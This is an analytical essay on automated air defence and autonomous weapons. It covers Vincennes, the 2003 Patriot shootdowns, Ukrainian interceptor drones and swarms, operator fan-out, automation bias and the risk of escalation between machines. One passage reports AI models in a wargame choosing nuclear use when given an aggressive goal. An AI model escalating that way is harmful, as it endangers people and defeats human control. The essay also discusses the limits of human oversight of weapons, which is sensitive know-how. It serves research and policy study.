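Another reason to accept automatic fire is that holding fire can lead to far more deaths than a mistaken shot. In the MIT slides, missing a missile kills up to thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft kills fewer than ten. Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning about the lorry applies here. If a missed missile kills 1,000 people and a mistaken shot kills 10, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the object is a missile exceeds 1 per cent. That threshold is higher when the object might be an airliner.

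### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship had Aegis, which combines radar, computers and missiles. Its crew took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

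The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review of the inquiry's findings by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft, which was flying towards his ship and did not answer warnings. A crew member checked its identification signal and got a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the crew member had to move the identification device's search area by hand and had left it on the airfield.

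Shortly before the launch, an officer reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, when it was climbing. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The data Aegis collected were accurate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

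The system's design may have contributed. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number had gone to an American jet landing on a carrier. An officer who looked up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft. Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and the Navy later changed the design of the controls and screens.

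People made this mistake, so the case does not show that automatic fire is dangerous. It is also poor evidence for automatic fire, because Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and its makers never claimed it could. A system set to fire at every unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship would have shot down the same plane.

Time was not the only problem. The frigate *Sides* had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held his fire because the aircraft did not behave like a combat aircraft. He was not in the gunboat battle, though, which may have made the aircraft easier to judge. Crowe mostly blamed Iran and concluded that the *Vincennes*'s captain had acted prudently, but Crowe was judging his own service.

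The captain also knew that waiting could be deadly. A year earlier, the captain of the frigate *Stark* had watched an Iraqi jet approach and held fire, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. If firing by mistake kills 290 people and waiting by mistake kills 37, firing saves lives on average only when the chance of an attack is above 89 per cent. A captain may put his own crew first, and he could have lost more than 37 sailors, but the case for firing still depends heavily on who else may be in the sky.

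### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the way the Army adopted the automatic mode. The Patriot's engineers took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard was unlikely to encounter friendly aircraft at that height, but many fly at the lower altitudes where the Patriot operates.

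The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they switched it on against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. After the war the Army was confident in the mode, and it reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become less skilled at tracking other aircraft.

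Ivor Caplin, a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars (Caplin, 2004). Both of the Tornado's crew died. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, and the Patriot's criteria for recognising such a missile were too broad. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training and "Autonomous Patriot battery operation" as contributing factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was operating without other units, which FlightGlobal (2004) attributes to the battery's communications equipment.

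Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. When radar interference made the system detect a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The system fired at once. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a nearby F-18.

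The officer commanded the launchers but did not know what his order would do. An Army board found that he could have stopped the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had taught them. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned to trust the software and that a battery "can be very much alone" on the battlefield, according to MIT Technology Review.

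The two aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the invasion, according to the US Army Research Laboratory, or two of eleven by Hawley's count. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent figure is also a misleading measure of the software, because the sky held many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. If 10,000 friendly flights and nine missiles pass the batteries, software that mistakes only one flight in 5,000 for a missile will still produce two wrong targets among eleven.

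After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. The units launched no more missiles in that war, and Iraq launched none at them. Hawley calls this lucky, because getting approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. He still supports highly automated defence against large numbers of ballistic missiles, as long as crews know when to distrust the system. One general asked him how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley has no full answer, and says people are very poor at this kind of supervision.

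### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

Ukraine first relied mostly on machine guns, jamming and some missiles to stop Shahed drones. In August 2025 it began to use interceptor drones widely. Pilots fly these drones, which cost about $3,000 to $5,000 each, far less than an air-defence missile.

Several makers have since added terminal guidance like that of strike drones. Britain helped to develop one such interceptor, the Octopus, which recognises its target from camera images, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Better Late Than Never* (2026). *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes a forest test in which software from the company SkyFall spotted a decoy Shahed long before the pilot could have. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, told the software to follow it and let go of the controls. He then pressed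 a button to approve the final attack.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that a newer system automates 95 per cent of the interception. The operator still selects the target and gives the command to attack, so the 5 per cent of the work left to a person includes the decision that matters most in this debate. Ukraine's rule that a person must verify the target is only a small disadvantage here because the Shahed is slow enough for someone to look at it.

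Software guidance was still rare in early 2026. Varenikova reports that SkyFall's interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions. SkyFall says that it can build 50,000 interceptors a month but that training enough skilled pilots is harder. Each pilot handles one interception at a time, and pilots are on duty around the clock. This fits the calculation above, in which the defender runs out of crews rather than time. SkyFall is also testing interceptors that launch automatically when a radar detects an attack.

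Jet-powered Shaheds cause a different problem. Interceptor crews told the BBC that some had become too fast for their drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). A slower interceptor can hit its target only by meeting it on the way, however quickly someone approves the launch. Ukraine has responded by using fighter jets and looking for faster interceptors. At least two Ukrainian companies were testing jet-powered ones in June, and one had shot down a Russian drone, according to Rozouvan's *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (2026).

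### Who counts the interceptions

Ukraine's published figures measure different things, and some don't show how many drones got through. Romanenko's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026) quotes the commander of Ukraine's unmanned air defences as saying in February 2026 that interceptor drones accounted for 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* quotes a minister as saying that the share of Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones had doubled. If interceptors had replaced machine guns and missiles, that share could double while just as many Shaheds reached their targets.

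The General Staff gives the most detailed figures on how many drones Ukraine stops. In October, Ukrainian forces shot down 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, or 75 per cent, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). They stopped 89 per cent of the conventional Shaheds and 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones. In the week of 22 to 28 November, they stopped 77 per cent of the jet-powered drones and 91 per cent of the rest.

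That week's total of 83 per cent cannot be compared with October's 75 per cent, because it includes decoys and the October count covers only Shaheds. The figures for jets alone suggest some improvement. Even so, jets made up fewer than three in five of the drones launched in the November week but about four in five of those that got through.

Other figures differ with who reports them and what they count:

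- Zelensky told the BBC in late November that Ukraine stopped about 70 per cent of the jets.
- The General Staff gave nearly 60 per cent over three months for one jet model, the Geran-4, in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*.
- A defence ministry adviser, speaking at a business summit, said that cheap interceptors let Ukraine stop as many as 90 per cent of Shaheds, in NV's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026).
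- An aviation expert on television put the rate for conventional drones at 95 to 99 per cent, in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026).

The expert's range is well above the General Staff's 89 to 91 per cent. At 89 per cent, eleven times as many drones get through as at 99. All of these sources are Ukrainian and have reason to show that their defences work. Zelensky also has reason to stress what those defences lack, since he asked for more Patriot missiles in the same interview.

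Rates near the front are harder to check. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports the General Staff's claim that Ukraine shot down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones in one week, or 91 per cent. The figures don't show which weapons shot them down. Some Molniyas also send no radio signal, and any drone that Ukraine didn't notice would be missing from the total, which would make the rate look too high.

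The 2026 war with Iran provides less evidence. Varenikova reports that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states fired hundreds of expensive missiles at cheap Shaheds. That shows the defenders had time to fire and that the cost of each shot was a serious problem, but not how often they hit. Zelensky says that Ukraine is now badly short of Patriot missiles and that the United States gives the Middle East priority. Automatic fire would not relieve that shortage, though Patriot crews still need automation to hit a ballistic missile.

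### Whether acceptance here carries over to attack

The argument that people are too slow applies poorly to attacks on ground targets. A missile flying at a ship will hit it unless someone acts within seconds, while a truck behind the front may drive away but seldom poses a lethal threat within the next half minute.

Targets are also usually easier to identify in the air than on the ground, where a truck's speed and direction reveal very little about who is inside. No civilian aircraft flies 5 metres above the sea at 900 metres per second, and a missile's course shows what it threatens.

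As with friendly vehicles at the front, a larger share of the software's targets will be wrong where more harmless objects are around. Suppose that it classifies an object correctly 99 times in 100, wherever it is used:

| Place | Harmless objects for each hostile one | Harmless objects among those marked as hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Closed airspace during a drone raid | 0.001 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Road near the front | 1 | 1 in 100 |
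| Road farther back | 9 | 1 in 12 |
| Airspace with regular civilian flights | 1,000 | 10 in 11 |

Real air-defence systems identify airliners correctly far more often than 99 times in 100, because they can use flight plans and identification signals. Still, the last row shows why automatic fire that is acceptable over Ukraine, which closed its sky to civilian flights in 2022, could be disastrous near a working airport. Airliners were still flying over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, when a Buk missile launcher operating apart from the rest of its battery shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed 298 people.

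Some defensive weapons now work in conditions more like those that attacking weapons face. Ukraine has ground robots armed with machine guns, and their software helps the guns pick out small drones. Both armies fly such drones over the same ground, so the software has to tell friendly drones from enemy ones, and soldiers or civilians may be standing behind the target. The reasons for accepting a ship's gun in open water hardly apply to these robots.

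*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that air defence has already lowered expectations of human control. Over four decades, it says, armed forces have come to treat a supervisor with almost nothing to do as adequate human control, without much public discussion. States' main justifications for automatic air defence, short warning times and inanimate targets, count against this argument because neither covers a drone hunting trucks. The study is more convincing about the supervisors themselves. If a trained Patriot crew failed to supervise one system well, an officer watching a screen is weak protection in an attack too.

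The pressure on reviews of counter-drone weapons has also grown since Hegseth's September memo. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that, under an updated version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction". A record that covers only the risks of waiting will make approval look safer than it is.

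The software is easy to adapt from defence to attack. SkyFall, which makes the interceptors, is quietly testing programs that recognise people. In the forest, its developers had a colleague walk around a clearing, pretending to be a Russian soldier. The drone's software locked on to him and waited for the pilot's order. Varenikova writes that telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones remains a major challenge. The test didn't address that problem, because the developers already knew which side their colleague was on.

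## How many drones can one person supervise?

The argument from mass is that a force with one operator per drone cannot match an enemy who launches drones by the hundred. This is an argument against human approval only if approving attacks is what keeps operators busy. Ukraine's interceptor crews spend most of their time flying, and software can take over much of the flying. The remaining questions are how many drones one person can oversee while still approving every attack, and whether that approval would be worth having.

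### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can manage "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it going again. A robot takes up the share of the operator's day that interaction makes up of the whole cycle, so

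fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 110 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can manage 12 of them. A drone that a pilot steers by hand can be left alone for almost no time, so one person can manage only one.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) treats the result as an upper bound for identical machines that work independently. Olsen and Goodrich expect real numbers to be lower, because dividing attention gets harder as the group grows. The operator has to work out which robot needs help and understand its situation before giving an order. If that adds 10 seconds to each turn in the example, the fan-out falls from 12 to 6.5. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of catching up on each robot's situation is probably the biggest limit,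 however capable the robots are. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, including Goodrich, describe their newer model as more accurate than those based on neglect time, but the old formula is enough to show where approval matters.

### Approvals that arrive together

Suppose each of the 12 drones flies for 20 minutes and makes one attack. Each drone needs 100 seconds of routine attention during the flight, and a 30-second approval raises that to 130 seconds. If the attacks are spread over time, this modestly reduces the number of drones the operator can manage, from 12 to nine.

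It becomes a large one if all the drones find targets at once. At 30 seconds each, the last of 12 drones waits five and a half minutes for its turn. If the targets are trucks that will reach a wood in two minutes, the operator can approve only four attacks. The number of separate targets one person can approve in a burst depends on how long the targets stay exposed and how long the person looks at each:

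| Time spent on each target | Exposed for 30 seconds | Exposed for 2 minutes | Exposed for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| 30 seconds | 1 | 4 | 20 |

If a person needs 30 seconds to check a target and has only 30 seconds to do it, 12 targets appearing at once require 12 people, so the force saves no personnel. If the window is ten minutes, one person can check all 12.

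An attacker can often keep approval requests from arriving all at once. Crews can launch drones at intervals, or have them circle until the operator is free, although circling uses up battery and gives the enemy time to shoot. Several operators can also share one queue, with whoever is free taking the next request. Twelve drones diving at one trench need only one approval, because approval is given per target. None of this helps much against an enemy who controls when the targets appear, as in an assault by many vehicles across open ground.

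### The OFFSET trials

The largest public test of one person commanding many machines comes from OFFSET, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. The roboticist Julie Adams of Oregon State University measured the workload of two "swarm commanders" at its final exercise, in November 2021 at Fort Campbell. A swarm is a group of drones or robots that coordinate and take orders as a group. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

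On the main days the team had 81 to 93 real ground and air vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. One commander at a time directed them using a virtual-reality headset, without seeing the site. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used the readings to calculate a workload score every five seconds. About 3 per cent of the scores (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload.

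The average score does not show the periods of overload. During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, 16 per cent of the scores were above the overload threshold. The longest continuous overload lasted a little over four minutes, while the commander was struggling with a failing network. The scores are also approximate. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the team estimated visual workload, probably a large part of this job, from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it every week.

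The commander made broad decisions, while software usually picked the vehicles and planned their routes. Before a mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. The commander started each phase, then added orders such as searching a particular building. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams compares this to selecting a "play" and making minor adjustments to it.

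In the trial, printed tags, a little like QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians and bombs. When a vehicle read a tag, it looked up the meaning in a table, which triggered the response. Commanders sent groups against particular tags, including a fortified one that several vehicles had to reach together. But nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a soldier or a farmer, as a person approving a real attack would. The trial is good evidence that one person can direct about a hundred machines, but it provides almost no evidence of how many attacks that person could approve.

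One hint comes from a commander who reported feeling "red lined" when forced to keep giving explicit orders because the software could not be trusted to pick the right vehicles. Approving attacks one after another is more like giving those orders than like starting a phase of a plan.

People other than the operator swapped the swarm's batteries, watched for safety and ran its network, although IEEE Spectrum wrote that people could manage the swarm "single-handedly". A different OFFSET team, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the human work into five roles, including an engineer who monitored the health of the machines. That team's commander did not control the swarm directly.

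### Swarms in Ukraine

Ukrainian swarms are far smaller. The best-known software comes from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine that says its systems have been in combat since April 2024. An officer who uses it said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which relays the Wall Street Journal. Other units had launched up to eight drones, and tests had reached 25. A mission takes three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator), down from nine, which is still one person per drone in a typical mission.

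Accounts differ on whether the swarms are being tested or are in regular use, as Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes. In May 2026 the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said they were in the test phase, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* finds that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, but warns against concluding that they have no value.

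Other Ukrainian systems let one person run several drones that do not coordinate much with each other.

| System | What software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Swarmer: usually one scout and two bombers | Plans routes and decides when each bomber attacks | Chooses the target, according to the company |
| Pasika, from Sine Engineering | Flies small attack drones to an area, where they circle | Identifies targets and orders the strike |
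| Lasar's Group: up to five heavy bombers | Flies each bomber along its route | Connects for a few minutes to line up each strike |
| Cargo drones of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion | Plans routes for the group and flies without GPS | Picks the area and takes manual control for the final minutes |

These systems automate flying first. The bombers of Lasar's Group often fly more than 25 minutes each way, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. If lining up a strike takes five minutes and launches are evenly spaced, the formula gives a limit of 11 bombers per pilot. The unit stops at five, perhaps because a raid works better when the bombers arrive close together. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) reports that the cargo battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it doesn't give the number of pilots or drones before and after.

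Pasika provides a little evidence on bursts. A soldier who uses it told The Straits Times (*Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*) that it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. The drones were already circling nearby, so he saved flight time, but a person still identified the targets.

It is less clear what "choosing the target" covers. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, says that either pilots attack by hand or operators select targets for the drones to strike, and that the technology is not ready to judge whether a target is relevant. But Forces News describes a person approving the swarm's strike, after which the drones of the first wave find their own targets. One approval then covers a whole group, so strikes don't have to queue for separate approvals, but a person may never have seen the particular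 man or vehicle that a drone hits. This matters little if the operator has looked at the trench and knows who is in it, but it matters a lot if the operator has only drawn a zone on a map.

Russia's V2U drones can coordinate their attacks without a radio link. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in the order of attack, and a drone that sees the one ahead miss takes over its target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind will follow it.

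Communication limits and price, as well as the need for approval, keep swarms small. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions overloaded the communication networks. According to Euromaidan Press, Sine Engineering's head puts the price of a swarm drone that finds and attacks its own target at $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night drone with terminal guidance costs roughly $700. He argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simple ones on hard missions. The Fourth Law prefers cheap drones with guidance, which it sells, and its head told AFP that swarms were "completely overrated".

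Drone crews also do work other than flying. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, and an officer of Ukraine's Nemesis brigade warned that launching interceptors automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed. Removing the person who approves attacks would leave most of those jobs in place.

### Approval in name only

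A force could keep human approval and still attack quickly by giving people three seconds to review each target, but they might approve whatever the software marks. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice automation bias. Army investigators found that it contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

Experiments disagree about how prone people are to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports even when it is wrong. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five experts supervising several drones accepted a false report that a person was in the scene. The bias got worse when the software explained its decisions, and the researchers suspected that time pressure added to it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data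 Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job.

Soldiers may do better than the more pessimistic studies suggest. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and a chance to change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think military education may explain this but cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey, which is very different from making a fortieth approval on a night shift.

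People can also trust a machine too little. As an example, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. The Pentagon's inquiry supports only a weaker claim, that the crew misread accurate data.

The best-known claim that operators approved strikes in seconds concerns Lavender, Israeli software that marked suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think these early reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, a stricter threshold would have changed the results more than giving operators longer to review each strike.

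Better software can weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software marks 100 vehicles, eight of them wrongly, and an alert reviewer catches six, leaving two wrong attacks. An improved version that makes only two mistakes also leads to two wrong attacks if the reviewer has stopped looking. A log of 100 approvals out of 100 doesn't show whether the software was excellent or the operator was inattentive.

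### A trial that could separate the limits

A useful trial would give the same operators the same drones, without live warheads, and change one thing at a time. Crews would draw lots for the number of drones per operator (say 3, 6, 12 or 24) and for the rule on attacks. Under one rule a person approves each target, under another a person approves each group of targets, and under a third the software attacks unless somebody stops it. Targets would appear one by one in half the runs and all at once in the rest. The targets would have to be real vehicles, some friendly or civilian, instead of printed tags.

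Olsen and Goodrich describe performance rising as an operator gets more robots, then levelling off when the operator can handle no more. If correct hits level off at the same number of drones under all three rules, approval is not the limit. If they level off earlier when a person must approve each target, the testers should add a second approver. If that closes the gap, the force is short of people, and keeping approval requires one more person. If targets still escape before anyone can look at them properly, however many approvers share the queue, approval itself is the limit. The testers should count hits per person employed, including those who launch drones and change batteries.

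To test whether operators really check each target before approving it, testers would have the software mark some wrong targets on purpose and count how many the operators reject. The wrong targets have to be rare, because operators who expect frequent tricks look harder than they would in battle. If one target in 50 is wrong, an operator must judge 1,500 targets to see 30 wrong ones, which takes about four hours at 10 seconds each. Even an operator who rejected all 30 might still miss up to about one in ten wrong targets. A force that wanted to rely on three-second approvals would need to repeat the test at three seconds per target.

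## Does one side's speed force the other to match it?

An army that gives its operators ten seconds to check each target may still fear a rival that skips the check. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare, but that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". He admitted that the Pentagon had not fully worked out how it would compete with such a rival. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) cites him to show that competition for speed pushes even reluctant states towards autonomous weapons.

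### When delegating pays

Suppose that two armies each choose between keeping human approval and delegating, which here means letting weapons select and attack targets without it. If both keep approval, each scores zero. Four quantities then determine the best choice:

- G, the advantage of delegating while the rival keeps approval
- L, the loss from keeping approval while the rival delegates
- M, the cost of the army's own machine errors, such as attacks on friendly troops or civilians
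- E, the expected cost of accidental escalation when both delegate

If both delegate, their advantages cancel out and each scores −M − E. If its rival keeps approval, an army does better by delegating when G > M, and if its rival delegates, the condition becomes L > M + E. The numbers in the table are invented, and M is 3 throughout.

| G | L | E | Score if the rival keeps approval | Score if the rival delegates | Best choice |
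|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | Keep 0, delegate 2 | Keep −8, delegate −5 | Delegate whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Keep 0, delegate −1 | Keep −8, delegate −5 | Delegate only if the rival does |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | Keep 0, delegate 2 | Keep −8, delegate −13 | Delegate only if the rival does not |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Keep 0, delegate −1 | Keep −4, delegate −5 | Keep approval whatever the rival does |

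When delegating is best whatever the rival does, both armies delegate and score −5, although both would score zero if neither delegated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement not to delegate would help them both, but each could gain 2 by breaking it.

When delegating is best only if the rival does it, neither side gains by breaking an agreement not to delegate. An army that delegates first lowers its score from 0 to −1, so it would delegate only if it feared that the rival was about to do so or had already done so in secret. If it puts the chance of that at *p*, keeping approval scores −8*p* on average and delegating scores −1 − 4*p*. Keeping approval is better as long as *p* is below 25 per cent. Information that cut the army's estimate from 40 per cent to 10 would make keeping approval its best choice, even if neither side's weapons changed.

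The model assumes that both armies are alike, but an army that cares little about whom it hits has a smaller M and may delegate when its rival would not. Agreement is harder between armies that differ in this way.

Battlefield evidence shows that whether one side's speed forces the other to match it depends on the weapon. A missile flying at 900 metres per second leaves a ship's captain the same 8 seconds to respond whether a person or a machine launched it. The ship benefits from automatic defence whether or not the rival requires human approval for its own attacks, so that defence is a response to the missile's speed, not to the rival's delegation.

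For a drone hunting trucks, G depends mainly on how early jamming cuts the link. It does not change if the enemy lets its own weapons attack without human approval, because that does not make the enemy's trucks any faster. Mykhailo Fedorov also expected Ukraine to need autonomy because of Russian countermeasures, not because Russia would hand attack decisions to machines.

The rival's choice matters most when machines fight each other, as when drones chase drones or software attacks a computer network. An army that waits ten seconds for approval could then lose every exchange. Even so, it should measure L against its best alternative, which might be more interceptors or better decoys.

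### Escalation between machines

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, think E could be large. They describe a crisis in which two swarms operate close together and each side's software must react to signs of attack within a split second or risk losing its drones. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and fires. The other then detects a real attack and fires back. Neither army could have tested this interaction beforehand, because neither has the other's software.

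They also fear deliberate attacks, because swarms put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, cost little and are hard to stop, all of which strengthens the incentive to strike first. Both men belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban on autonomous weapons, but they accept that the escalation they describe would not occur against an enemy that has none.

Simple programs can produce extreme results without malfunctioning. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. If one program always charges 27 per cent more than its rival, and the rival always raises its price to match, a $100 price passes $23.7 million after 52 rounds. Weapons that answer each attack with a slightly larger one would escalate in the same way until they ran out of ammunition.

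The best-known comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), one firm's program had sold about 35,000 futures contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, as their price fell rapidly. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price stabilised. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause allowed the wider market to recover, though it was praising its own safeguard.

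Altmann and Sauer point out that a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, but no authority can impose a pause on two hostile states. Each state would have to stop its own weapons and trust the other to do the same, and jamming could keep the order to stop from reaching the weapons. Low prices also attract buyers, who can slow a crash, whereas attacks provoke retaliation. Exchanges can cancel mistaken trades, but the deaths caused by a mistaken attack can't be undone.

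The comparison also exaggerates the speed of physical combat. Two swarms that are 10 kilometres apart, each flying at 100 kilometres per hour, need three minutes to meet. If they are circling 500 metres apart, they need nine seconds. Keeping swarms apart therefore works as a kind of circuit breaker, and armies could agree on a minimum distance in advance. Distance does not delay attacks on computer networks in this way.

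Horowitz focused on speed and reduced human control in a talk on autonomous weapons and deterrence, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He argues that fighting at machine speed can bring either victory or defeat sooner, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he explains that this is dangerous between nuclear powers because leaders who fear losing before they have time to think may decide to launch nuclear weapons on the first warning, or give commanders authority in advance to launch them.

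Horowitz also gives reasons to think others exaggerate the danger. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. War plans already account for a rapid conventional defeat, and software that detects a missile sooner could give leaders more time. He concludes that no empirical evidence yet settles the matter, at least for nuclear weapons. He expects the greatest risk early on, while people trust a new technology more than it deserves.

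### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND used a wargame to explore how such a crisis might develop. The game was set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems. The human players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

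The fighting in the game escalated until it killed people, and the first deaths made it "a different game after that", Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The machines escalated in ways players did not expect and could not manage. Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. A government that hands control to a machine makes its threat harder to withdraw, which may frighten the enemy into backing down. If both governments do it, neither can easily back down. RAND's team also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an enemy wants to de-escalate.

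RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. One game cannot show how often escalation would happen. It also cannot show that speed was the cause, because researchers would need to play the same crisis without autonomous weapons and compare the results. League and Dawson (2026) add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames generally use too few runs, leave many variables uncontrolled and encourage players to act when real leaders might wait.

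League and Dawson's own small experiment shows how much the rules can matter. AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and in the first two versions they found a way out of the conflict. In the third, League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so they treat the effect of the goal as a hypothesis, but it is still a reason not to attribute escalation in RAND's scenario to machine speed alone.

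### Faster target lists in the war with Iran

The 2026 American campaign against Iran tested speed at an earlier stage, when software recommends targets. According to the official whom Steckler cites, AI raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 5,000, while the military carried out about 340 strikes a day.

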